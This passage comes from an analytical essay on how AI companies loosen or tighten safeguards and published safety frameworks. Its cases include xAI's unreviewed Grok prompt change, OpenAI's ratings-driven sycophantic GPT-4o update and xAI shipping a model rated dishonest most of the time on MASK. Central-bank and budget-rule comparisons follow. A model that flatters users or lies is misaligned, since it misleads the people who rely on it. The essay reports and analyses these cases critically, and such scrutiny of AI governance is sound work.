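OpenAI also both tightened and loosened ChatGPT's restrictions, depending on the subject and the user. In October 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on X that the company would relax restrictions it had introduced out of concern for users' mental health. He acknowledged that these had made ChatGPT less useful and enjoyable for many people without mental health problems. He wrote that OpenAI had now reduced the serious risks and could safely relax the restrictions in most cases. He said a more personable version would come within weeks, and verified adults would get access to erotica in December.

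OpenAI announced this loosening, which responded fairly directly to users' complaints. Altman's post contained no error rates. Later that month, OpenAI reported that an updated model gave 65% to 80% fewer unsatisfactory answers in several kinds of sensitive mental health conversation. These figures support the claim that the model had improved, but they don't measure the effects of relaxing the restrictions.

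OpenAI loosened its safeguards more slowly than it had announced. It released a warmer model, GPT-5.1, in November, but postponed the adult content from December to early 2026, then postponed it again in March 2026. Its public promise to loosen safeguards by a set date may have been no more binding than a promise to keep them strict.

A year later, on 30 October 2026, OpenAI tightened its rules on violence. *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ChatGPT will withhold practical details about weapons and security systems from teenagers, even when their questions seem innocent and nothing in the account suggests violent intent. It will give all users less detail about past mass attacks, including information available elsewhere online. It can also end a conversation when a user seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may pause the account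 if this happens several times.

OpenAI knowingly accepted more false positives here. The label "tightening" is based on the wording of the policy, and no error rates support it yet. The company reported more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, but a referral count could rise because of more violence, better detection or a lower threshold for calling the police. OpenAI promised to publish its first public report on violence prevention in early 2027.

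The new policy's limits on past attacks apply "regardless of a user's age or reason for asking", so neither a historian nor someone pretending to be one can get an exception by explaining a project. This rule prevents the bargaining that can lead to a soft budget constraint, but it also restricts some users who have good reasons for asking. It limits ChatGPT's discretion within a conversation, but not OpenAI's discretion to change the policy later.

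OpenAI can also vary strictness by age. Its 2025 plans would allow verified adults more than before, while its 2026 rules allow teenagers less, so describing ChatGPT as looser or stricter overall would hide these differences. OpenAI estimates age from behaviour and other signals, and adults it mistakes for teenagers can prove their age through an outside service.

### Changes that nobody had asked for

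Safeguards can also change without staff giving in to users. In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when X users asked about unrelated subjects. xAI said that somebody had changed Grok's standing instructions early on 14 May, directing it to give a particular response on a political topic. The change broke the company's internal policies and bypassed its normal review. xAI did not name the person.

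This change affected political content rather than a misuse filter, and no user had pressed for it, but it showed that someone with access could get around xAI's existing review process. The rule requiring review therefore did not amount to precommitment. In response, xAI published Grok's instructions, added checks to stop employees from changing them without review, and set up round-the-clock monitoring. Users had noticed the problem within hours because the odd answers appeared in public, but they would have had nothing to notice if the same person had quietly lowered the threshold of a biology classifier.

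A few weeks earlier, users' approval of answers, rather than any individual complaint, had helped weaken a safeguard at OpenAI. On 25 April 2025, the company updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. The model became strikingly sycophantic, flattering users, endorsing bad ideas and encouraging negative emotions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. It explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which, together with other changes, had weakened the main signal that kept flattery in check.

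Users tend to reward agreeable answers, and training on millions of these small preferences made ChatGPT more flattering without anyone at OpenAI having to decide that it should be. A rule about when staff may change a classifier's threshold would not have applied. If ratings can weaken a model's honesty in this way, they might also weaken its refusals, since a user who wanted a harmful answer is unlikely to give a refusal a thumbs-up.

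The case also counts against replacing judgement with fixed tests. Before the release, OpenAI's standard evaluations and a trial with a small group of users gave good results. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and chose to go ahead. It later called this the wrong decision and said that it would let such concerns block a launch even when the metrics looked good. Staff with the discretion to act on their unease could have stopped an update that a fixed rule requiring good scores would have approved.

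### Gaps in the public record

These cases don't show safeguards steadily weakening. Anthropic tightened its hacking safeguards before relaxing part of them, and OpenAI promised more freedom for adults a year before restricting talk of past attacks. But counting the changes in each direction is a poor measure of erosion, because ten small improvements to a coding filter wouldn't make up for one serious loosening of a biology filter.

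The cases are also few, and they are public either because they went wrong publicly or because companies chose to announce them. A company has much more reason to publicise a large fall in false positives than to announce that a filter now misses more. Suppose a company makes ten recalibrations and ten loosenings in a year, and announces every recalibration but only two of the loosenings. Outsiders would see twelve changes, most of them reassuring. Companies could also underreport tightenings, which would bias the record the other way, because some of those are embarrassing too. It was users and outside testers who drew attention to how much Fable 5's new classifier was affecting ordinary work in July.

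Users complained before the August biology update and before OpenAI's October 2025 announcement, and the strictest change to Fable 5 came after the US government intervened. This fits the expectation that companies hear about false positives constantly and about misses in occasional shocks. The timing doesn't prove that complaints caused each relaxation, because Anthropic had promised to narrow its biology filter before most users had tried it and might have done so on the same day without complaints.

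It is mostly unknown who made the decisions. Altman announced the changes to ChatGPT but may not have chosen them, and Anthropic's posts attribute its actions only to "we". Staff could have decided on the August update by using their own judgement about complaints or by following an unpublished internal rule that set a maximum miss rate, and the announcement could have been the same either way.

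## How published safety frameworks changed between versions

Companies can retune a classifier in private, but they publish their safety frameworks, so anyone who has kept an old version can compare it with the new one to see which promises have changed. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) makes this comparison for the twelve AI developers that published frameworks in connection with the 2024 AI Seoul Summit.

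Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, collected 43 framework files, 9 companion documents, and any explanations the developers had published for their revisions. Seven of the developers had issued more than one version. Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions and identified 710 "commitment instances". Each instance is either a promise tracked from the old version into the new one or a promise that appears only in the new one.

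### How Zhu coded a change

Zhu defined a commitment as any statement in which a company undertakes to do something, whether the wording is "must" or only "may". For each commitment in the older version, Zhu looked for a counterpart in the newer one and recorded whether the company had kept, strengthened, weakened, removed or relocated the commitment. A relocated commitment appears only in a companion document or a list of recommendations.

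A change is material if it alters what the commitment covers, what triggers it, who has to act, how firmly it binds the company, how much the company discloses, or what follows from a given result. Changing "will" to "may" is material, as is dropping an item from a list that begins with "including", but rewording at the same strength is not. Zhu counted a commitment as weakened if a revision made it stricter in one respect and looser in another.

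Zhu then read only the company's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or blog post, and judged whether a reader could learn from it that the commitment had changed and in which direction. Meta's changelog clearly meets this test because it states that "Do not release" became "Deploy with mitigations" for models at the "high" risk threshold. Microsoft used to discuss improvements to its framework every six months and now does so at least every twelve months. Its changelog mentions "adjusting the update cadence" but not in which direction, so Zhu coded the change as partially announced. OpenAI dropped a commitment to keep enabling external research and government access to its releases, leaving only a discretionary clause on outside evaluation. The change counts as silent because none of the twelve items in OpenAI's changelog mentions it.

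Let M be the number of material changes in a revision, of which the company announced A, partially announced P and left S silent. The silent revision rate then has two forms:

strict rate = (S + P)/M

lenient rate = S/M

When Anthropic moved from version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy to version 3.0, A was 28, P was 31 and S was 27, for a total of 86. The strict rate, which counts both P and S, is 67% (58/86). The lenient rate, which counts only S, is 31% (27/86).

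### What the count found

| Revision | Weakened, removed or relocated | Strengthened | Added | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 47 | 10 | 22 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI beta to 2 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% | 11% |
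| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft 1 to February 2026 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | 11 | 4 | 9 | 71% | 25% |
| xAI, four revisions | 43 | 23 | 22 | No account | No account |

Zhu followed about 540 old commitments, and a little over 40% of them were weakened, removed or relocated. Among the commitments that changed materially, the share was 75%. That share stays between 67% and 78% when any one company is left out, and it falls to 70% without the changes that strengthened a commitment in some ways and weakened it in others.

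The 75% figure also excludes the 173 additions. If every addition counted as a strengthening, weakenings would make up 48% of all material changes. That is the count most favorable to the companies, since some new commitments bind them very little. The count also gives every change equal weight, so Microsoft's longer review interval matters as much as the end of Anthropic's promise to pause. The figures therefore show that companies often loosen existing promises when they revise a framework, but they don't measure how much weaker the frameworks have become overall.

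In the eight revisions that came with an account, the accounts left out 64% of material changes on the strict reading and 30% on the lenient one. These figures exclude xAI, which explained none of its revisions. The length of an account made little difference to how much it left out. Accounts with more separate items tended to leave out less, though eight revisions are too few to be sure. Anthropic has published a redline, a copy with every edit marked, for five of its revisions, but not for version 3.0. In one of the five, Zhu found that the redline showed all five material changes, while the changelog and version history alone left two of them unclear. Zhu proposes requiring companies to list every material change.

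On the strict reading, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. Weakenings were more often silent in seven of the eight revisions, but some of those seven contain only two or four strengthenings. Zhu's test of the difference also treats each change as independent, although one team usually writes the whole account of a revision. On the lenient reading, the gap shrinks to 33% against 30%. Companies mentioned the subject of a weakening about as often as the subject of a strengthening, but were less likely to say whether the rule had been weakened or strengthened. Zhu draws no conclusion about motive, since the people who write a changelog may just be more interested in what they have recently added.

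The most serious limitation is that Zhu was the only person who coded the changes. Claude models helped with the first pass and also did all the independent checks, using Zhu's codebook. Two of them recoded a sample of fifty commitments. They agreed closely with Zhu on whether a change was material and on its direction, scoring at least 0.92 on Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. On whether the company had announced the change, they scored only about 0.6, below the 0.667 that researchers usually require even for tentative conclusions. When Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, the strict rate fell from 67% to 64%, but the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%, so the lenient rate evidently depends heavily on how one reads a vague changelog. Anthropic, which makes Claude, also accounts for about a third of the changes, although the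 result on direction holds when those changes are excluded.

### Weaker text and unchanged practice

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. xAI and Google DeepMind revised their frameworks during the study, so the researchers could compare the versions.

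In February 2025, xAI's draft framework committed the company to having outside experts attack its safeguards. By August, xAI said only that it "may" give vetted outside teams unredacted versions of its publications. It also changed a commitment to notify law enforcement immediately to a statement that it may notify them. Google DeepMind's revised framework replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function". It removed the number and dates from a threshold that had described AI progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x)" from the rates of 2020–2024. It also began to allow comparisons with competitors' risks to inform release decisions. Zhu notes that Google DeepMind's announcement of the revision described the definitions as "sharpened".

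None of this shows that either company took fewer precautions. Stelling and colleagues point out that a company can improve its internal process while simplifying what it publishes, or drop a commitment because it was badly designed. The three councils may still meet every week. Because breaking a published framework can now bring a fine in California, a lawyer might also advise a company to remove a promise it intends to keep. Commitments can also move to another document. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy no longer contains detailed plans for security audits, but a separate compliance document still provides for regular testing and independent review in more general terms.

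A weaker promise matters to outsiders even if the company's practice stays the same. They can hold the company to less, and its next change in practice might not break any published commitment. The word "may" gives the company back discretion it had given up, even if the company never uses it.

### Anthropic's pause commitment

Until 2026, Anthropic's framework contained the best-known promise in any of these documents. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as a public promise not to "train or deploy" models able to cause a catastrophe until the company had safeguards that kept the risks acceptable. The table shows that promise and its exceptions at three stages.

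| Version | If the required protections are not ready | How rivals' behaviour matters |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | Anthropic pauses scaling or delays deployment | It might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe |
| 2.0 to 2.2 (October 2024 to February 2026) | It promptly reduces the risk with interim measures that give equal assurance, and pauses training of comparable or stronger models until security is adequate | It might lower its safeguards if a rival passes a danger threshold, or is about to, without equivalent protections |
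| 3.0 (February 2026) | It makes no general promise to pause | It delays if it has a clear lead, or if all relevant rivals have strong protections and it does not |

Anthropic first moved away from the pause in October 2024, when it made interim measures an alternative. Zhu found no mention of this change in Anthropic's account. According to GovAI, the same revision also widened the exception for rivals. If Anthropic used that exception, its policy required it to acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and to invest heavily in persuading the US government to act.

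Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic itself promises to keep protections against chemical and biological misuse at least as strong as its existing ones. Stronger measures, such as security that could stop state-backed attackers from stealing a model, became recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic also added a public roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments", alongside the regular Risk Reports. If a decision to go ahead depends heavily on the argument that rivals pose similar risks, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the Risk Report.

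The new policy changes what happens when Anthropic knows little about its rivals. Under the old policy, it kept the stronger safeguards unless it found that a rival was going ahead without them. Now it has to delay only if it has "clear evidence" of its own lead or "strong evidence" that every relevant competitor is safe. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, gives his own views in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He says competitors' precautions are very hard to observe, and he expects these conditional promises to have little effect either way.

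Anthropic's official reason is a collective action problem. If a careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful one would no longer be able to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic adds that this situation had not yet arisen.

Karnofsky puts more weight on flaws in the old design. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching the next thresholds within two years. He saw no way to be secure against state-backed attackers by then without something close to a pause, possibly lasting years. Because declaring that a model had crossed a threshold would have been so damaging, he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that it had not. He doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable judgments, but he didn't want its risk assessments to depend on resisting that pressure.

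He also describes a wide gap between being unable to show that a model is safe and being able to convince others that it is dangerous. In May 2025, Anthropic turned on stronger protections because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after work that included a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He argues that a company that paused as soon as it could no longer show that its model was safe would look alarmist and encourage its rivals.

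Critics accept much of this account but draw a different lesson from it. Gallagher wrote *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* for the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies' policies. Gallagher argues that the old policy failed because it applied to Anthropic alone, and that companies should not write the standards by which others judge them. *The Voluntary Brake*, a commentary on the change, observes that a commitment can weaken without disappearing once it depends on what rivals do. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* complains that Anthropic no longer commits to holding back potentially unsafe models if someone else has released one first, and that other companies now have even less reason to make such a commitment.

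GovAI's researchers first viewed Anthropic's changes negatively but became more positive. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they thought it better for the company to admit this than to leave in place a promise it wouldn't follow. They still worried that other developers would copy the loosening without the new reports, and that people who had taken the pause commitment as binding would trust Anthropic less.

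Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. He wants outsiders to judge a revision on its merits, without presuming that any loosening is bad. This is reasonable for readers who can judge the merits, but many of the relevant facts are private. In Barro and Gordon's model, a promise holds because outsiders withdraw their trust after a breach. If they waited to be convinced that a breach was unjustified, a company with a plausible explanation would lose little by breaking its promise.

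### Time inconsistency, learning or a conditional promise

Anthropic's promise depended on what rivals did, though less so at the start. The exception in the 2023 version covered only an extreme emergency, so most readers could reasonably ignore it. By late 2024, it covered a competitor reaching the same capabilities with weaker protections, which was quite likely to happen. Anthropic never announced that it was using the exception and instead rewrote the policy, partly because Karnofsky expected that invoking the clause would alarm nobody and that other companies would learn they could drop such commitments when convenient.

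Learning explains the change in the security requirements fairly well. Anthropic learned how hard it was to protect its models and how slowly evidence of danger accumulates, and it could not have known either very precisely in 2023. Competition is harder to present as something the company learned later. Karnofsky himself says that the poor prospects for regulation were not new, and the original proposal for policies of this kind, which he developed with the evaluation organisation METR, already discussed what a cautious company should do if others rushed ahead.

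Time inconsistency in the strict sense requires that somebody relied on the promise and that the company had reason at the start to want to be bound by it. Somebody probably did rely on it. GovAI notes that eleven other companies adopted similar frameworks, and that these helped shape laws in California, New York and the European Union. A legislator who expected companies to pause on their own would have had less reason to require it. It is more doubtful that the company had reason to want to be bound. Karnofsky says he never considered unilateral pause commitments a good idea and would have argued for a much less ambitious policy had he known how hard it would be to revise. He wrote this while defending the change, and he can't speak for everyone who adopted the policy in 2023.

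Anthropic made the promise when the most demanding thresholds were far away and dropped it when they looked close. That timing is consistent with a company giving in to temptation, but also with one that learned what it would take to meet a threshold's requirements only as it approached that threshold.

If Anthropic had learned only that its targets were unrealistic, it could have replaced the promise with binding, realistic ones. Instead, its main unconditional promise on safeguards is to keep protections it already had, and it can miss its ambitious goals without having to delay a model. GovAI suggests undemanding commitments that Anthropic could have added, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before it deploys models above a certain level of capability. Karnofsky says his experience with the old policy made him generally favour fewer commitments when their consequences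 are hard to foresee. That is a serious argument for discretion, but it came from a company that the rule would have burdened.

The evidence therefore best fits the view that Anthropic made a conditional promise, widened its conditions as the burden of keeping it came nearer, and also learned something about what was feasible. It does not establish time inconsistency, because nobody has shown that Anthropic in 2023 would have chosen to be bound in the circumstances of 2026. The change is still a loosening, because the promise now binds the company less, though GovAI found that Anthropic had not lowered any protection already in place.

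### xAI's honesty threshold

A company can also leave a rule's wording alone and apply it to fewer cases. According to Gallagher, the framework that xAI published in August 2025 barred the company from deploying a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. Zhu quotes the December 2025 version, which made "a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK" xAI's condition for "system deployment". This rule is about as clear as any in these documents, because it specifies a test, a threshold and a consequence.

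One week after publishing the August framework, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%. xAI said the threshold didn't apply because the model was meant for coding, but the quoted sentence contains no exception for coding models.

xAI's position is not absurd, because a test of lying in conversation may reveal little about a tool that mostly edits software. Gallagher replies that the risk of losing control of a model is arguably greater when it acts on its own, as coding agents do. But even if xAI was right about the test, it could have written the exception into the framework a week earlier, when it must have known that a coding model was nearly ready. Outsiders would then have known which models the limit covered before they saw a score that broke it.

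xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49%, just inside the limit. In June 2026 it replaced the number with a general statement that it applies acceptance criteria to each risk it identifies, and it published no account of the change. Zhu's method counts this last step as a weakening. It could not have registered the release of Grok Code Fast 1, because no text changed that day. A study of revisions will miss any loosening that a company achieves through interpretation, so Zhu's figures can understate the erosion of a promise as well as overstate the erosion of a practice.

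Gallagher describes two disputes from February 2026 in which a company that wanted to release a model also decided what its own safety rule meant. OpenAI classified GPT-5.3-Codex as highly capable in cybersecurity, which on a natural reading of its framework also required safeguards against the model pursuing goals of its own. OpenAI called the wording ambiguous and said those safeguards applied only if the model could also act independently over long periods, an ability it had no robust way to measure. Google released an updated Deep Think mode that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro, but at first said the older model's evaluations still covered it. Google later said it had also run further safety tests, but did not publish them.

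Meta narrowed the range of models its safety framework covered without changing the version number. The original version 1.1 covered models that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. By late March 2025, Meta had replaced it with another file labeled version 1.1 that covered only models that exceed those capabilities, so a citation of "version 1.1" could refer to either file.

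### Decisions by leaders and decisions by staff

Changing a framework is very different from relaxing a filter after a week of complaints. Karnofsky began pressing for the new policy in February 2025 and needed a year to get it, and the board then had to approve it. Releasing a model above a published threshold is also hardly a routine adjustment, though it is less clear who at xAI decided that the honesty limit did not apply to a coding model.

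Zhu's results concern promises made by companies, so they provide no evidence that staff with discretion gradually weaken operating safeguards. Most of the people who loosened those promises could also have loosened any internal rule, so a rule that bound only the safety team would not have preserved the pause commitment.

Karnofsky reports that maintaining Anthropic's jailbreak protections involved many departments and included handling customers' complaints about false positives and requests for exemptions from the classifiers. Gradual erosion would begin with small decisions like these. The Responsible Scaling Officer took part in many of them. When somebody proposed changing a classifier or exempting a customer, colleagues often pointed out that Anthropic would have to explain the change in the next update of its public safeguards report. Karnofsky believes that the company became more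 resistant to jailbreaks than it would have been without something like the policy.

His account suggests that a framework can restrain staff even though leaders are free to rewrite it. It is one insider's recollection, with no figures on how many exemptions Anthropic granted or refused. He also had a reason to emphasise this effect, because version 3.0 relies on the embarrassment of missing a public goal to supply much of the pressure that was supposed to come from the threat of a pause.

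## What central banks and budget rules show about commitment

Karnofsky's account of how a framework restrained Anthropic's staff relies on one insider's memory. Economists have better records of what happened after central banks and finance ministries promised to restrain themselves. Those records cover dozens of countries over several decades and include many promises that failed.

### Five kinds of commitment

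The most detailed kind of commitment is an instrument rule, a formula that tells officials what to do. In 1993 the economist John Taylor published the best-known one, for the interest rate of the US Federal Reserve:

i = π + 0.5y + 0.5(π − 2) + 2

Here i is the interest rate, π is inflation over the past year and y is the percentage by which output exceeds its trend. If inflation rises from 2% to 4% while output stays on trend, the interest rate should rise from 4% to 7%. Taylor did not want officials to follow the formula mechanically. No major central bank has bound itself to it, and most commitments leave officials more discretion than the formula would.

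| Arrangement | What it fixes | What officials still decide | Rough equivalent for a safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instrument rule | The interest rate, by formula | Almost nothing | A formula for a classifier's threshold |
| Inflation target | The result, often 2% inflation | The interest rate | A maximum miss rate |
| Legal independence | Who decides | The interest rate, and sometimes the goal | A safety officer whom executives can't overrule or dismiss |
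| Currency board | The exchange rate, with foreign reserves behind the local money | Almost nothing | A promise to switch a model off if it fails a stated test |
| Numerical budget rule | A limit on the deficit, debt or spending | What to tax and what to buy | A cap on the number of exemptions |

### Legal independence and inflation

Central bank independence has the longest research record. Alesina and Summers (1993), in *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance*, compared sixteen rich countries, using average inflation figures for 1955–1988 that are reproduced in Macmillan's *Inflation and Central-Bank Independence*. Countries whose politicians controlled the central bank tended to have higher and more variable inflation, but political control showed little sign of affecting growth or unemployment. Barro and Gordon's model predicts the same pattern because discretion in the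 model raises inflation and, on average, brings no benefit.

Many governments then changed their laws. The St. Louis Fed's *Central Bank Independence and Inflation* reports that none of 72 countries had a strongly independent central bank in the 1980s, but 28 of 96 did by 2003.

Sixteen countries are too few to separate the effect of independence from the effect of whatever led a country to adopt it. Posen (1995), in *Declarations Are Not Enough*, argued that banks and other financial firms usually dislike inflation, and that where they have political influence, they secure both low inflation and an independent central bank. On this view, independence without such support may not lower inflation for long. The Congressional Research Service's *Central Bank Independence and Economic Performance* similarly objects that the studies may have found only the immediate cause of low inflation. It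 also questions how researchers turn the wording of laws into numerical scores.

Campillo and Miron (1997), in *Why Does Inflation Differ across Countries?*, tested more explanations at once, using average inflation in 62 countries from 1973 to 1994. Once they held other factors constant, central bank independence and exchange-rate arrangements explained almost none of the difference in inflation between countries. Inflation was lower in countries that were politically stable, traded more and could raise ordinary taxes easily. Campillo and Miron attach significant caveats to all of these results.

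The result on trade still fits the theory of time inconsistency. Surprise inflation weakens the currency, which hurts more in a country that imports a lot, so the government there has less to gain from it. In the model of safeguards, this corresponds to a smaller b, the gain from being laxer than people expect. A company might therefore strengthen its commitment more by reducing what it gains from loosening safeguards than by declaring its safety team independent.

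*When Does Policy Reform Work?* (Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues, 2008) tracks inflation within 52 countries from 1972 to 2005 and records when each passed a major law making its central bank more independent. Across all 52, independence was associated with inflation about 9 points lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When the countries are grouped by how tightly institutions constrained the people in power, those with intermediate constraints had about 24 points less inflation after reform. A few hyperinflations enlarge that figure, and at the median inflation rate the drop is about 11 points.

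Countries with strong constraints showed no effect, probably because they had little excess inflation to remove. Where constraints were weakest, most estimates also showed no effect, although the researchers often couldn't rule out that these countries did as well as the intermediate group. Zimbabwe gave its central bank more independence in 1995 but still had hyperinflation later under President Robert Mugabe. The researchers call their results correlations, because governments often reformed the central bank as part of a wider attack on inflation. In Chile and Bolivia, inflation had begun to fall before the reform.

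They also doubt that time inconsistency explains very high inflation in poorer countries. Governments there mostly printed money to pay for politically useful spending they couldn't otherwise finance. Those governments are more like a company that ignores harm to outsiders than one that breaks a sincere resolution. If the pattern holds for AI companies, an independent safety officer would add little where a strong board already restrains the executives, and possibly nothing where the chief executive controls the board.

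Acemoglu and colleagues also found that government spending rose in the countries with intermediate constraints, by about 1% of GDP soon after the reform and about 5% in the long run. This result is less robust than the one on inflation. Politicians who could no longer reward supporters with new money apparently used the budget instead, which the researchers call a seesaw effect. In Colombia, where the central bank became independent in 1991, a president facing a scandal over drug money in his campaign raised public employees' pay substantially.

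The same thing could happen at an AI company. If a rule fixed the miss rate of a biology classifier, staff under pressure could still widen verified access, send blocked requests to a more capable fallback model or redefine which requests count as harmful. The rule would then look successful even though the safeguards as a whole had become weaker.

### Pressure under an unchanged law

Legal independence doesn't prevent politicians from pressuring a central banker in private. In *Political Pressure on the Fed*, Drechsel (2026) went through the daily schedules of US presidents from 1933 to 2016 and found more than 800 meetings and calls with Federal Reserve officials. Richard Nixon had 160 of them and Bill Clinton had 6, although the Federal Reserve's legal position was much the same under both.

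A president may meet the Federal Reserve's chair for advice during a recession rather than to apply pressure, so Drechsel built the analysis around late 1971, when the motive was unusually clear. Nixon wanted easy money before the 1972 election and met the chair, Arthur Burns, 17 times in each of the last two quarters of 1971. Nixon's secret recordings and Burns's private diary both document the pressure. Burns does not admit in the diary to giving in, but the votes of the committee that sets interest rates suggest that he may have. In Burns's time as chair before the election, 20 of 22 dissenting votes favoured tighter policy than the committee chose. Between the election and Nixon's resignation, 12 of 17 favoured easier policy.

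In Drechsel's statistical model, ten extra interactions in a quarter immediately lower the interest rate by one percentage point and raise the price level by about 4% after several years. Six months of pressure at half Nixon's level raises prices by about 7% over the following decade, or roughly 0.7 points of extra inflation a year. The pressure does not improve output or unemployment.

The method assumes that pressure initially lowers interest rates and raises prices, so the evidence is how much prices rise and for how long. The results also depend heavily on one episode in 1971, the year Nixon ended the dollar's link to gold. It helps that adding Lyndon Johnson's pressure on the Federal Reserve in the 1960s gives similar results, and that a model of 1971 without the data on meetings produces only a short-lived rise in prices.

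Pressure also raised expected inflation much more than an ordinary cut in interest rates did. Drechsel attributes this to publicity, since newspapers reported on the presidents' pressure and people adjusted their plans. Sottiaux's Codex resets were also public, and customers came to expect more resets. If a head of product publicly gave in to pressure over a misuse safeguard, outsiders might likewise expect less of every other safeguard the company runs.

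### Commitment in the laboratory

Governments choose their own commitments, which makes it hard to tell what the commitments themselves achieve. Duffy and Heinemann (2021) avoided this problem in *Central bank reputation, cheap talk and transparency as substitutes for commitment* by having students play a version of Barro and Gordon's game under different arrangements.

In most versions, one player acted as the central bank and four others forecast inflation. The instructions described water moving between two containers, so that players' opinions about inflation wouldn't affect their choices. Forecasters earned money for accuracy. The banker earned most with inflation at 40 and unemployment at 120, but unemployment averaged 140 unless the banker surprised the forecasters, so the banker had a constant incentive to surprise them. Each round had a one in six chance of being the last, which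 gave the banker some reason to protect a reputation.

Under commitment, the banker acted before the forecasters. In all the other versions, the banker saw the average forecast and then acted.

| Arrangement | Average inflation (target 40) |
|---|---|
| Commitment | 45 |
| Discretion, committee of three bankers | 67 |
| Discretion, banker announces an intention first | 69 |
| Discretion, forecasters also know the economic shock | 75 |
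| Discretion alone | 75 |
| Discretion, intention announced and actual choice revealed | 78 |
| Discretion, actual choice revealed afterwards | 79 |

Theory predicts average inflation of 80 from a banker who ignores reputation, but it also allows 40, because the players had enough future rounds to make a good reputation worth keeping. With discretion alone, inflation averaged 75, so reputation removed only about an eighth of the bias. Telling forecasters afterwards exactly what the banker had done made no significant difference. Unemployment varied more under discretion alone than under commitment, although the main argument for discretion is that it steadies unemployment. This was partly because the bankers kept changing and each had a different strategy. Unemployment varied least with the committees, whose members stayed the same throughout.

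This is bad news for a company that hopes to make its promises credible by publishing what it did, but the experiment differs from real settings in two ways. Forecasters could respond to a surprise only by expecting more inflation, whereas regulators can fine a company and customers can leave. Commitment was also perfect because the banker had no second move, and no real institution can bind itself that well.

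Discretion did better in an earlier experiment by Jasmina Arifovic and Thomas Sargent, where three-quarters of sessions reached the efficient outcome. But the banker in that experiment chose without seeing the forecasts and so couldn't deliberately exploit them. Duffy and Heinemann's order of moves is closer to an AI company's situation, because the company usually knows what regulators and business customers have decided before it changes a filter.

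### Budget rules that governments often break

Many governments limit their own deficits, debt or spending by law or political agreement. Reuter (2015), in *National numerical fiscal rules*, examined 23 such rules in eleven EU countries from 1994 to 2012 and found that governments kept them in only about half of the years. The rules still had an effect, since after a breach the deficit, debt or spending in question tended to move back towards the limit. A rule can evidently serve as a benchmark for officials and the public even when governments often break it.

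Reuter (2017), in *When and why do countries break their national fiscal rules?*, extended the work to 51 rules in twenty countries and again found compliance of about 50%. Governments complied more often where independent bodies monitored and enforced the rule, and where someone issued an alert as soon as a breach looked likely. Compliance was also comparatively high for rules in coalition agreements, perhaps because a coalition partner can leave the government. The state of the economy made little difference on average, which weakens the argument that recessions forced governments to break their rules. However, Reuter counted a breach even when an escape clause might have permitted it, and nearly a third of the rules had such a clause.

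Penalties changed governments' plans more than their results. Slides by Reuter (2015), in *Numerical Expenditure Rules*, compare forecasts with actual spending for 2000–2014.

| Spending rules | Forecasts that complied | Years in which the government complied |
|---|---|---|
| With sanctions or automatic correction | 94% | 67% |
| With neither | 35% | 58% |

The two groups differ by 59 points in the forecasts but only 9 points in the results, possibly because officials who face a penalty write forecasts that avoid it. Work by Jeffrey Frankel and Jesse Schreger, discussed in Reuter's 2017 paper, supports this explanation. They found that governments' forecasts became biased when a country was in danger of breaking the EU's deficit limit, and less so where an independent institution did the forecasting. An AI company that assesses its own models before deciding whether its own rule applies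 is in a similar position to a finance ministry that forecasts its own deficit.

Independent monitors may also be a sign of good government more than a cause of compliance. *Numerical compliance with EU fiscal rules* (2020), a paper from the secretariat of the European Fiscal Board, finds that countries with better governing institutions comply more with the EU's common rules. Similarly, a company that invited outside monitors would probably be more careful than its rivals in other ways too.

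### Gradual reinterpretation and sudden collapse

Officials can weaken a rule without changing its threshold, as EU governments did with their limit on deficits, 3% of GDP. In November 2003, France and Germany were both over the limit, and the EU's finance ministers voted to suspend the disciplinary procedure against them. The European Court of Justice annulled that decision the next year. In 2005, governments kept the 3% limit but let countries cite more circumstances to excuse a breach. xAI similarly kept its honesty threshold but decided that it did not apply to a coding model.

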